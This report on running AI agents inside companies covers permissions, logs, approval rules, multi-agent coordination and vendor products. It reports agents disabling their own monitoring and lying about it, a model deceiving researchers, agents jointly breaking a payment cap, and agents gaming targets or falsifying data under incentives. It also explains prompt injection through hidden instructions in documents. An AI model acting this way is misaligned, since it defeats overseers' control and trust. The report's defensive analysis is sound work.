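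Neely calls the evidence thin either way. Perhaps the most relevant result is from customer support. Frontier Research's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed study of 5,172 workers in which AI assistance increased the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. The gains were concentrated among less experienced workers, as one would expect if the assistant supplied some of the know-how that people normally pick up on the job. But the workers could still notice when its advice was wrong, and support work has many similar cases and plenty of written records.

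The agent could handle the doubled invoice more easily by asking the sales director whether anyone promised the customer anything. It would have to suspect that something was missing and work out whom to ask. The answer could then go into the company's map, where the next agent would find it. A company could record much of its unwritten knowledge this way, but doing so would take months and some of its employees' time, so the map would contain very little of it on the day of installation.

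## Deciding what agents may do

The agent that credited $600 to the architecture firm's October invoice needed permission to change the billing records. It could have used the account manager's permissions or its own. That choice determines which records the agent can open, whose name appears beside the credit, and whether the agent still works after the account manager leaves the company.

### Borrowed access and separate identities

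An agent with borrowed access works through an employee's account. If an account manager can open contracts and issue credits but can't open salary files, the same limits apply to her agent. Setup is quick because the company has already decided what she may do. Microsoft's *Agent identity* describes one version, in which the employee signs in and the software exchanges her token, a temporary digital pass, for one that carries both the agent's identity and her permissions. The billing system can then record that the agent made a change on her behalf.

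Many employees can open far more data than they ever look at. An account manager with 60 customers may have access to the records of 4,000. She would never read them all, but an agent could in an afternoon, so access that was safe to give her may be too broad for the agent.

Borrowed access also works only when an employee is using the agent. An agent that checks for overdue invoices at three in the morning runs on its own, so it needs an agent identity, which is a separate account with its own permissions. Microsoft recommends agent identities for scheduled tasks, monitoring and sending email from the agent's own mailbox. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* adds that separate accounts let a company distinguish an agent's actions from an employee's and keep agents out of the most critical security roles.

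With a separate identity, however, what the agent can see no longer depends on who is asking. This can happen with OpenAI's workspace agents, which teams build in ChatGPT and can also use in the messaging program Slack. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), an agent in ChatGPT can use the asker's own connection to a program where the program supports it. In Slack, it generally uses a connection that the agent owns or its builder set up, because Slack can't pause the run while each person signs in. Suppose a finance director connects an agent to the accounting program and adds it to a channel with 80 members. Unless she restricts it, a trainee in the channel could ask for figures that the trainee's own account wouldn't show. Administrators can control who publishes agents with shared connections, but somebody still has to decide which connections are safe to share.

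Separate accounts can also share a weak point. In Microsoft's system, a template called a blueprint holds the credentials agents use to sign in, while each agent's identity holds its permissions. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a security perspective* (2026) points out that someone who stole a blueprint's credentials might affect every agent made from it.

### Limits, logs and reversals

Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task requires. In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a 2026 column on corporate AI and hacking, the Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook recommends separating permission to view from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send. If an agent can draft a payment reminder but not send it, a mistake in the draft does little harm.

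For finer control, OpenAI lets administrators and builders restrict the values an agent may enter. A refund tool, for example, could accept only amounts up to $100. This is firmer than an instruction to the model because the software rejects larger amounts whatever the model outputs.

But tight limits make agents less useful, because each restriction takes away some of the context they rely on, such as the contract in the invoice example. A company therefore has to decide task by task how much to restrict them.

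Logs record what an agent read, which tools it called and who approved its actions. They should come from the harness, since a model's own account of its work may be false. As of April 2026, OpenAI exported such logs in batches of roughly ten minutes, and 99% of entries appeared within half an hour. That is fast enough for finding out why a customer's discount changed, but too slow for stopping an agent that issues a wrong refund every two seconds, or 300 in ten minutes. Lee also warns that logs can accumulate personal data and trade secrets, so a company must also decide how long to keep them and who may read them.

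Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. The billing system can cancel a wrong credit with an opposite entry, but a company cannot undo an email that a customer has already read. A payment to the wrong bank account falls somewhere in between. OpenAI's software lets a company restore an earlier version of an agent, which corrects its future behaviour but does not recall anything it has already sent. OpenAI advises administrators to set expectations for review, approval, rollback and incident response before they widely introduce agents that can change other programs. A company can also make some actions reversible by delaying them. For example, holding payments for 24 hours before they leave the bank gives staff time to notice an odd one.

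### Microsoft Agent 365

Microsoft launched Agent 365 in May 2026 to apply controls like these across a whole company. Its central feature is a registry of agents, including those the company builds with Microsoft's tools, those from Microsoft's partners and any the company registers itself. *What's new in Microsoft Agent 365* (Microsoft, 2026) explains that a single list is useful because a sales team might build agents in Salesforce while a data team uses Databricks, and each platform may keep its own records. For connected agents, the registry shows where each agent was created, who owns it and which tools it uses. On some platforms, it also shows what people asked the agent to do, what it did and whether it succeeded.

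In November, Microsoft began giving its agent identities to agents from other companies, including Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. The rollout is due to finish in December. An administrator can then revoke an outside agent's access through the same system used for Microsoft's own agents.

According to Microsoft's product page, administrators can limit the users, data and tools available to each agent, and write rules that retire inactive agents, flag those without an owner or block risky ones. In October, Abdo (2026), writing for Microsoft in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, announced continuous assessment of each agent's risk. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, reports that the new features can stop an agent from making changes, require a person to intervene or shut the agent down. Agents are comparable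 to insiders because, like dishonest or careless employees, they already have legitimate access when they do something wrong. Giving an agent a separate identity lets security staff restrict it while the employee who uses it carries on working.

Agent 365 covers permissions better than it covers the other parts of a company AI harness. It can show that an agent issued 300 refunds, but the company has to supply the refund policy. To connect another platform, an administrator has to choose what to connect, grant access and verify the connection, with changes on both sides. Microsoft has made this easier by adding a setup wizard and removing the need to store passwords for some connections, but the administrator still has to decide what to connect and what access to grant.

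On 17 November 2026, Microsoft reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. This is good evidence that businesses have a great many agents and that a single registry can list them, but it is poor evidence of useful work. A company that registers 500 agents and uses 20 adds 500 to the total. Once a company connects an outside platform, the registry also adds that platform's agents automatically. Microsoft notes that software may create and destroy agents quickly. It does not require a separate licence for each agent, so registering another costs little.

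More informative figures would include how many of the 50 million finished a task last week and how often staff had to reverse the result. Microsoft acknowledges that the growing number of agents raises the question "is it worth it", and has released a preview of an analytics tool to help customers answer it.

### When a person should approve

An approval rule specifies which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's consent. One way to write such a rule is to compare the effort of checking an action with the harm a mistake would cause.

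Suppose an online shop's agent proposes 10,000 refunds of $40 each, and 2% of them are wrong. If the shop loses the whole amount each time, the 200 errors cost $8,000. Reviewing each refund for three minutes would take 500 hours, which costs $15,000 at $30 an hour. The review would cost $7,000 more than the errors, even if it caught all of them. The same agent also prepares 100 supplier payments of $20,000 each, with the same error rate. The two wrong payments would cost $40,000, while reviewing all 100 would take five hours and cost $150.

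Review is worthwhile when *p* × *c* × *L* > *r*, where *p* is the chance that an action is wrong, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, *L* is the loss from an error and *r* is the cost of one review. Here *r* is $1.50. With 2% errors and a perfect reviewer, the shop should check any action where an error would lose more than $75. If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to about $94. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the threshold with a perfect reviewer is $300.

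The inputs also affect one another. A reviewer who approves 98 of every 100 requests may stop reading them carefully, which would lower *c*. Customers may discover that the shop pays small claims without reviewing them, which would raise *p*. The shop could guard against both by checking a random sample. Reviewing 500 of the 10,000 refunds would cost $750 and should find about ten errors, so twenty would be a clear warning. A daily cap on the total amount refunded would limit losses in the meantime.

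A vendor can ship this calculation and the software that enforces it, but it cannot know *L* for every customer. A clinic's agent that reschedules appointments handles no money, yet one mistake could delay a cancer scan. The clinic and the shop might use the same agent with the same error rate and need very different rules.

Vendors can offer presets. OpenAI's cautious preset requires a person to approve actions that change something, unless the builder decides otherwise. At the shop, that would mean spending $15,000 on checking to prevent $8,000 of errors. A preset loose enough to allow the refunds without approval might also allow the supplier payments. Somebody who knows the business has to adjust the rules, and until then a newly installed system either interrupts people too much or takes risks that nobody has considered.

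Agents could do part of this work, which supports Wells's prediction. The day after he made it, OpenAI released a plugin that lets administrators manage their staff's access through conversation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026), the plugin can grant requests that meet preset criteria and send the exceptions to a person, and it never exceeds the administrator's own permissions. OpenAI's IT department uses another agent to handle employees' requests in Slack, and automated workflows resolve about 45% of the department's support tickets.

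An agent could similarly propose approval rules based on a company's past approvals, and a chief executive who trusted the proposals could accept them all at once. But past approvals show how far the company trusted its employees, and an agent that misreads the refund policy could repeat the mistake 300 times in ten minutes, much faster than an employee could.

### Prompt injection

Someone can also cause an agent's errors deliberately through prompt injection, which means planting text in a document, message or web page that the agent mistakes for an instruction. In Lee's example, an AI system is summarising a document from a client that contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address, and the system treats the instruction as legitimate.

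This can happen because the employee's request and the client's document both reach the model as text in the same context window. The harness can label them, but the model still has to judge which instructions to follow. People fall for forged letters too, but an agent may read thousands of documents a day, and an attacker who finds wording that works can try it on every company that uses the same product.

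The harm depends on what else the agent can access. An agent that can only write summaries will at worst write a bad one, but an agent with access to the customer list and to email could leak the list. An attack of this kind needs one program that contains text from outsiders and another that can send out something valuable. Suppose that 15 of a company's 40 programs are of the first type and 10 others are of the second. Each pair is a possible route for an attack, so an agent with access to all 40 programs offers up to 15 × 10 = 150 routes, while an agent with access to only one type offers none.

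The standard connectors that make a company AI harness cheaper to build also make a single mistake more dangerous. Shared knowledge adds to the problem, because a falsehood planted in it can spread through the company as easily as an accidental error.

One defence is to instruct or train the model to ignore commands in the material it reads, and another is to filter out suspicious text. Neither is enough by itself. If a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who learns from failures may have a higher chance.

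Lee therefore advises companies to restrict, in the systems themselves, which data an agent can reach and where it can send them, so that a deceived agent can do only limited damage. An agent that summarises documents does not need the full customer list or permission to send messages to arbitrary addresses. These restrictions work even if the model does not recognise the trick. They do not help when an agent's job requires it to do all of the risky things together, as customer support often does by having the agent read messages from strangers, look up accounts and reply. Human approval can catch some of the remaining cases if the request looks odd to the reviewer.

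OpenAI's security overview describes permissions, approvals and logs in some detail but gives no figure for how often they stop an attack. Without that figure, a buyer can't realistically estimate *p* for an action that an attacker may be trying to trigger.

### Incidents in autumn 2026

Agents sometimes exceed their authority even when no one is attacking them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents weakened the monitoring of their work. One disabled automatic alerts to the security team, and the other removed a monitoring link from a program and then falsely told the user it had not. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence and said it had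 no satisfying explanation yet.

These cases are a strong argument for keeping monitoring and logs where agents cannot change them. They occurred at a company with its own safety researchers, and a firm with two people in its IT department might take much longer to notice such behavior.

OpenAI had already had trouble with a model's persistence in September, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra before it reached customers. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried in internal tests to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar describes the decision as a cancellation, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes it as a delay. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that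 the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

Persistence is also one of the three things OpenAI considers necessary for agents to do meaningful work. A company wants an agent to chase a missing invoice through four systems, but not to try to get around a refusal from the fourth. A more capable model will not necessarily make that distinction.

The largest loss of the autumn came on 29 October, when human hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), Binance found that nine days before the theft, an attacker had used an internal AI tool and an engineer's compromised computer to gain control of two developers' systems. Binance did not describe this as prompt injection.

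Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, considers the use of the victim's own AI the only new element of the theft. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he attributes the rest to familiar methods, including the abuse of an over-broad permission, and says that none of them required a model. The theft is therefore weak evidence that AI agents are uniquely dangerous, but better evidence that an intruder can use a company's AI tools, and whatever access they have, for other purposes. As Lee argues, a company must check whether it allows the task as well as who has signed in.

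Binance also had to build new procedures for revoking authorisations during the attack, which it said slowed its response. The thieves moved 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes, and they were still withdrawing funds nearly four hours after the first theft. Lee recommends preparing in advance a "kill switch" that immediately disconnects an agent and withdraws its permissions.

### Who answers for the harm

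Under Korean law, a company that handles personal data is still responsible for protecting it when using an AI agent. Lee cites Article 29 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which requires the company to take safety measures, and Article 26, which requires it to supervise any contractor that processes the data on its behalf. Both duties apply even if the company buys the agent from a famous technology company.

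Lee expects disputes over a breach to depend on whether the company's safeguards matched the risk and whether excessive permissions or poor controls made the harm worse. A breach does not automatically make the company liable. Permission settings and logs would be evidence in these disputes, and a company that had accepted a vendor's default settings without examining them might find them hard to defend.

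Contracts can shift some of the cost of an incident to the vendor. Lee advises companies to agree with their vendors on how soon each must report an incident, which records the vendor will provide, who repairs the fault and how the two will share the damages. But the company keeps its own legal duties even if a clause makes the vendor responsible.

Lee's analysis gives a chief executive good reason to hesitate before installing an agent with one click, because the company would still be responsible for permissions that nobody there had chosen. Lee recommends that the security and legal departments review an agent together from the start of its adoption. The analysis concerns personal data in one country, so it does not establish who pays when an agent sends $20,000 to the wrong supplier, and courts elsewhere may divide responsibility differently.

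## Coordinating agents and learning from results

Suppose a software firm charges $50 a month for its product, and the head of sales wants to charge new customers $40. Someone has to estimate how many more people would buy, what they would cost to support, and how many of the firm's 4,000 existing customers would demand the lower price too. In a company AI harness, this job would probably go to an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results.

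For now, people do most of this coordinating themselves. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that only a little over 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point in a week.

### How an orchestrator divides the work

OpenAI released its Agents API in public beta on 10 September 2026. An API lets one program use another, and this one lets developers run agents on the harness behind Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), a developer can get a working agent with a single request that specifies the task, model, tools and environment (the computer on which the agent works).

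The orchestrator in this system is the main agent, and its helpers are subagents. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the harness gives the main agent tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents. By default, up to six subagents can run at once. For the price cut, the main agent might create three subagents to study likely sales, support costs and existing contracts.

Each subagent has its own context window, so the one reading contracts can read hundreds of them without filling the main agent's window. But a subagent starts with only the information the main agent passes on. If the main agent leaves out that the cut applies only to new customers, the sales subagent may estimate the effect of a cut for all customers, and its answer will still look reasonable. OpenAI therefore advises developers to give each subagent a clear question and a description of the expected result.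 It also recommends leaving steps that depend on other results to the main agent, which can't calculate the effect on profit until it has all three answers.

Subagents inherit the main agent's MCP tools and credentials, and they share its files. This saves setup, but it conflicts with least privilege, because the subagent estimating sales doesn't need access to contracts. Subagents that edit the same file can also undo each other's changes.

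The main agent then has to check the subagents' answers. It can compare them, open the records behind a surprising figure or ask a subagent another question. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) includes a simple model of the benefit, in which the combined answer fails if any part contains an error that the main agent missed. If each of three subagents is wrong 10% of the time, independently, at least one will be wrong 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). A main agent that catches three-quarters of the errors reduces the chance of a missed error to about 7% (1 − 0.975³). But it catches errors by noticing inconsistencies, so it will miss an error that all three subagents copy from the same outdated price list.

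### Keeping a job going for days

The price review might start on Monday and need an answer from the finance director, who is away until Thursday. OpenAI's *Agents API* describes a session as a lasting record of one agent's work. OpenAI stores the session's state so that the agent can pause and later resume where it stopped. The harness can alert the company's own software when the agent needs input, and a person can redirect the agent while it works.

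A long job also produces more text than a context window can hold. As a session nears the limit, the harness compacts it by replacing earlier material with a summary. OpenAI says the summary preserves what the agent needs to continue, but a summary can omit details that seemed irrelevant at the time and matter later, such as a clause about price guarantees.

Two other features save space in the window. Tool search loads a tool's description only when the agent needs it, which helps when a company has connected 40 programs. The agent can also write code that makes many tool calls and filters the results. For example, the code could go through the billing records of all 4,000 customers and pass the model only the number who pay $50.

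One early customer, Ciridae, reports that its score on its own evaluation rose from 0.71 to 0.85 with the new API. OpenAI chose the testimonial, so the gain may not be typical. Another customer, Long Lake, says it can now set up agents in hours, and that the API supplies the harness while the environment and context remain Long Lake's own. This fits Wells's view that software around the models was the missing part, and that vendors can supply it quickly. But a developer must still gather the tools and instructions before sending a single request, so the process is not yet as simple as one click by a chief executive.

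### Why teams of agents fail

Two coding agents working together can do worse than one working alone. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code, and the agents could message each other at any time. The researchers merged the two sets of changes and tested both features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features. Messaging reduced the number of conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. The agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises and misjudged what their partners were doing.

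Those models are now more than a year old, and later work suggests that poor organisation caused much of the trouble. *Relic* (2026) presents a system for organising agents and tests it on 47 tasks of the same kind, using Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. A single agent completed 26, an ordinary pair 13, and a pair using the new system 28. The system alone raised the pair's total from 13 to 28, but the difference between 28 and 26 is too small to show that two agents beat one.

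*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It compares eleven models and separates the difficulty of combining scattered information from that of working with another agent. Coordination accounted for 80–86% of the loss, and changing the prompt recovered a substantial part of it. An earlier analysis by Cemri and colleagues examined seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), concluded that changing prompts was not enough. About 42% of the failures came from the design of the system, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop, and about 37% from misunderstandings between agents. The two findings are compatible if prompts can fix some of the misunderstandings but the other failures need a redesign.

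Adding more agents doesn't seem to help much. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 debates in which groups of agents discussed a question over several rounds and got it wrong. The agents failed to correct an error in 94.9% of these debates, which is almost true by definition when a debate ends in a wrong answer. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Of these, 91.2% also contained some kind of error, but agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in only 8%, compared with 60% of the failed debates.

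Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting agents search for evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. The tests used fairly small models that anyone can download, so these rates probably overstate the problem for the best current models. *CoCoBench* (2026) found that average success on simulated physical tasks fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but the strongest models lost comparatively little, which supports that guess.

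Larger teams also need more computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that one type of team needed 44.3 rounds of reasoning for a task, 6.2 times as many as a single agent.

The orchestrator is often the weak point. In four systems that *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) examined, its planning and routing caused 67.7% of the failures, and tool errors by the other agents caused the rest. The orchestrator was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the share may well differ today. Routing errors are hard to notice because, as *OrchestraBench* (2026) points out, a task sent to the wrong agent can still produce a plausible answer. In the pricing example, a subagent with only marketing data might still return a plausible estimate of support costs.

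### A price change across departments

The two agents in a CooperBench task at least had compatible goals, and the researchers could test the result as soon as the agents finished. In a company, the goals of sales, support and finance can conflict, and no quick test shows whether a new price was right.

Suppose the sales agent predicts that the cut would raise the number of new customers from 200 to 260 a month. Each month's new customers would then bring in 260 × $40 = $10,400 a month instead of 200 × $50 = $10,000. The sales agent has a target for new customers, so it recommends the cut.

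If each customer costs $5 a month to support, the extra 60 will cost $300, which reduces the gain from $400 to $100. If support costs more than $6.67 per customer, the new customers would be worth less to the company than before. The sales agent has no reason to look up the support cost, since it comes out of the support agent's budget.

The finance agent, which is responsible for cash, forecasts that 200 existing customers will ask for the lower price and get it, at an immediate cost of $2,000 a month. Each month's new customers add $100 to monthly profit, so even if none of them ever leaves, monthly profit will take 20 months to return to its old level. All three agents' figures can be correct, and whether the cut makes sense still depends on the firm's goals. It is attractive if the firm wants to grow over five years, but a mistake if it needs cash this winter.

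An orchestrator can put these figures together, but it can't learn from the company's records which kind of firm this is. The chief executive has to set the goal, perhaps the highest profit over five years, provided that monthly profit never falls by more than $1,000. On these assumptions the cut meets the five-year goal but breaks the monthly limit, so the orchestrator can reject it without consulting anyone. It could also ask the sales agent for an alternative, such as a cheaper plan with fewer features. If an alternative meets both conditions, a person should still approve it, because a bad price affects thousands of customers and is awkward to reverse. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a similar arrangement, in which people set the strategy and agents carry it out.

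As with approval rules, a vendor can supply the software but not the five years or the $1,000. If the head of sales thinks the limit is too cautious, only the chief executive can decide.

Agents might also ignore a shared limit that they know about. *EAIR* (2026) describes a test in which agents handled five contacts with a simulated customer over a quarter. Together, they were allowed to pay at most $40 in compensation, and each agent could approve up to $20 on its own. The payments exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those, several agents had made payments that were each within the rules. The test used ten models, so the problem was not limited to one. As with the refund limits, the payment software can enforce the cap by keeping a running total, but somebody first has to identify each limit that departments share.

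Judgement is harder to build in. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to move money between business units after reading conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, each of whom had private information. The models scored between 79 and 93 for obeying the constraints, but only between 58 and 70 for matching the boldness of the plan to the company's situation. Some models simply adopted one adviser's view. The models were small or older, each attempted 13 scenarios once, and a single model wrote both the advice and the decision. The gap between the two measures is therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

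Better organisation also helps. *Do AI-Native Biotechs Need Departments?* (2026) reports that a simulated drug company with human-style departments improved substantially once it had a shared memory and a committee to resolve conflicts. The paper also proposes organising agents around decisions instead of departments. One group of agents would then be responsible for the whole pricing question, including the support costs.

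A company could also let its agents bargain with each other. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents with private information reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average, where ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25. With the cost of delay included, they captured 66.2% of the possible value, compared with 96.4% for ideal bargainers. Two departments' agents would probably agree on a price eventually, but the agreement might come late and might not suit the company.

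### Running a business by trial and error

Wells hopes agents will eventually learn such judgement from results, once running a software business becomes "a reinforcement learning problem", as he puts it on the Y Combinator page. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries an action, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Wells's agents would try new features, prices and advertisements, with financial results as the score. He expects the cost of code and content to fall a thousandfold, so that agents can test many variations at once. He also expects them to find strategies no person would find, and compares these to AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which commentators at first thought was a mistake.

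The simplest version of this is an A/B test. The company shows each visitor to its website one of two versions at random and counts how many in each group buy. Suppose that 3.0% of visitors buy now, and an agent has written a new page that raises this to 3.3%. The number of visitors needed for each version is roughly

*n* = 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the current purchase rate and *d* is the difference to detect. The 16 comes from two conventional choices. The test should detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time (its power), and it should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference. Here *n* = 16 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.003², or about 52,000 visitors per version. A product with 2,000 visitors a month would need about 104,000 for the two versions, which would take more than four years.

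Having agents write more pages does not solve this, because it does not increase the number of visitors available for testing. Testing ten versions would take about 520,000 visitors, which is more than 21 years of traffic. Running more tests also makes false winners more likely. If agents test 20 useless changes separately, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look like a significant improvement (1 − 0.975²⁰). Wells wants winning changes to reach every product at once, so a false winner would reach every product too.

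The best reply is that a business doesn't need a scientist's standard of proof. If neither page would do any harm, the company can keep whichever is ahead. After a month, with 1,000 visitors to each version, the better page would be ahead about 65% of the time, and after a year, about 91%. Agents that make many cheap, harmless changes this way could improve a product steadily without ever being sure which changes worked. The method works well for headlines but poorly for prices, because a wrong price can cost far more than a right one gains.

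### Getting answers sooner

Pooling data across products is the remedy that suits Rocketable's plan for a large portfolio. Fifty products with 2,000 monthly visitors each have 100,000 in total, enough to finish the test in about a month. This works if the products respond alike. If the new page raises purchases by 0.6 percentage points at half of them and does nothing at the rest, the average gain is 0.3 points, and the agents will install the page on all 50 products, including the 25 it doesn't help. A vendor with thousands of customers would have more data than any portfolio, but the data would also be more varied, and customers would have to let the vendor learn from their sales.

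Agents can also try larger changes. Doubling the difference from 0.3 to 0.6 points cuts the number of visitors needed to about a quarter, so the test takes a little over a year. But changes that good are rarer, and a large change that fails does more damage during the test.

The third option is to measure something that responds faster than purchases, such as free trials. Suppose 20% of visitors start a trial and 15% of those later buy, which gives the same 3.0% purchase rate. Detecting a rise in trials from 20% to 22% takes about 6,400 visitors per version, or just over six months in total. However, the extra trials may come from people who were never going to pay. If the share of trial users who buy falls from 15% to 13.6%, the agent has increased trials but purchases stay at 3.0%.

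### When the measure improves and the business doesn't

An agent with a retention target could hide the cancel button. Fewer customers would leave that month, the agent's score would rise, and reinforcement would teach it to use similar tricks. Refund demands and bad reviews would come later and might appear in another department's figures. Profit is a better score because it includes more of the consequences, but an agent can still raise this quarter's profit by neglecting repairs.

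Pressure to hit a target may encourage such behaviour. In the compensation test, the researchers also varied the pressure on agents to meet a service target. Average payments rose from $62.83 under mild pressure to $71.96 under strong pressure, while the success rate on the target stayed at 7.3%. The share of runs in which agents jointly broke the cap rose from 70% to 87%, although with only 30 runs in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The 70% rate is arguably more worrying, because those agents broke the cap without any warnings from a manager.

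The wording of a goal can also affect how agents behave. *CoffeeBench* (2026) reports no misconduct in a simulated coffee market when agents were told to maximise profit, so its next experiment set a revenue target and threatened to replace agents that missed it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) uses 40 scenarios to compare prompts that order an agent to reach a figure with prompts that only give it an incentive to. An agent that falsifies data under orders may be obeying too literally, but one that does so for the incentive has chosen to cheat. A company that scores its agents on profit and lets them choose the method creates that incentive.

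Companies can protect themselves by tracking complaints and refunds alongside the main score, and by calculating that score in a system that agents can't change. They can also keep a random group of customers on the old version and compare them with the other customers much later. For a product with annual subscriptions, this comparison takes at least a year. If agents started work on 24 February 2027, their first new customers would not come up for renewal until February 2028.

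## What OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others sell

Several vendors already sold agents to businesses when Wells made his prediction on 24 August 2026, but a chief executive could not install any of them across a company in one step. OpenAI Frontier, which covered a whole business, required a negotiated contract and engineers. ChatGPT Work was easy to switch on but served one employee at a time. Since August, products that are easy to switch on have spread quickly, and vendors have started adding features that teams and departments can share.

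### What OpenAI sold in August

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI announced Frontier, a platform for large companies to build, run and manage agents. Frontier is the OpenAI product closest in design to a company AI harness. It connects data warehouses, customer databases and internal programs so that all of a company's agents can use the same business information. Each agent has its own identity and permissions, and the platform includes tools for evaluating the agents' work. Customers can also bring in agents that they or another vendor built.

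Buying Frontier takes much more than a click. OpenAI first opened it to a limited set of customers, including Uber, State Farm and Intuit, and offered its own engineers to work alongside their staff. Beam, a cloud-computing vendor, lists Frontier as a separate purchase from ChatGPT with custom pricing, so a chief executive has to talk to a salesperson before seeing a price. Because Frontier already existed, a company-wide agent platform was not a new idea in August, but Wells added the prediction that it would take a single step.

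ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on 9 July, is much simpler to start using. *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Work, an agentic tool for automating business workflows* (Wheatley, 2026) describes it as a mode of ChatGPT that acts across a person's apps and files. It breaks a goal into smaller tasks, works on them over long periods and asks for approval before sensitive actions. An account manager could ask it to find every contract that expires this quarter and list them in a spreadsheet and a slide presentation. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*, Enterprise customers were among the first to get it, and customers on the smaller Business plan followed within days.

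Two weeks after the launch, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* listed Work as on by default for Enterprise members unless an administrator turned it off. So a month before Wells wrote, OpenAI had given entire workforces access to an agent without their chief executives clicking anything. But Work started only when an employee asked, and it worked on that employee's task.

Workspace agents, which a team can share, came closer to serving a department. OpenAI made them generally available on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans on 22 May. But someone has to build each agent, and a company with 30 processes to hand over would need 30 agents.

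### Google's Gemini Enterprise

Google launched Gemini Enterprise on 9 October 2025, more than ten months before the prediction. It combines a chat application for employees with search across a company's records and a collection of agents. It replaced Agentspace, Google's earlier product for searching company data. Gemini Enterprise connects to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google Docs, and to outside programs such as Microsoft 365, Salesforce and SAP.

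An employee can ask a question whose answer draws on several of these programs, or use one of Google's agents, such as one that researches a topic and writes a report. Employees can also build agents without programming by describing the steps and choosing the data. Administrators control the agents from one place, including those from the company's own developers or other vendors. At launch, Google charged larger companies from $30 per employee per month and sold a version for small businesses at $21.

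Gemini Enterprise can therefore cover many departments, and a small firm can start without a long negotiation. But before agents can use company records, an administrator has to choose the system employees sign in with, connect each data source and authorise access. For some sources, the administrator also decides whether Google copies the content into an index or searches it in the original system. Searching an index is usually faster, but a change to a contract may take time to appear there.

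These steps are easiest for a company that already runs on Google Workspace, because Google holds its documents and its employees' user accounts. Suppose a furniture maker keeps its documents in Workspace and its financial records in SAP. An administrator could connect the documents fairly quickly, but connecting the financial records requires someone with authority over the SAP system, who may reasonably question whether an agent needs access to the payroll tables.

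In April 2025 Google also introduced Agent2Agent, an open standard meant to let agents from different vendors discover what each other can do and give each other tasks. It complements MCP. The furniture maker's Google agent could use MCP to read a document, then use Agent2Agent to pass a delivery problem to a logistics company's agent. Agent2Agent only handles the communication between them, so it does not settle which company pays if the second agent sends the lorry to the wrong town.

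### OpenAI's dots

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its annual developer conference. A dot is an always-on agent that belongs to one person. It runs on the model GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer and browser, so it can keep working when its owner's laptop is closed. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, reports that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and that its owner can message it in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams.

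ChatGPT Work waits for a request, whereas a dot also looks for things to do. When its owner is busy, it reads the connected apps using tools that can't change anything. OpenAI calls this proactive research. Reynar repeats OpenAI's example of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot found the omission, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. This initiative matters for Wells's prediction because agents that wait for requests can't run a business whose employees don't know what to ask for.

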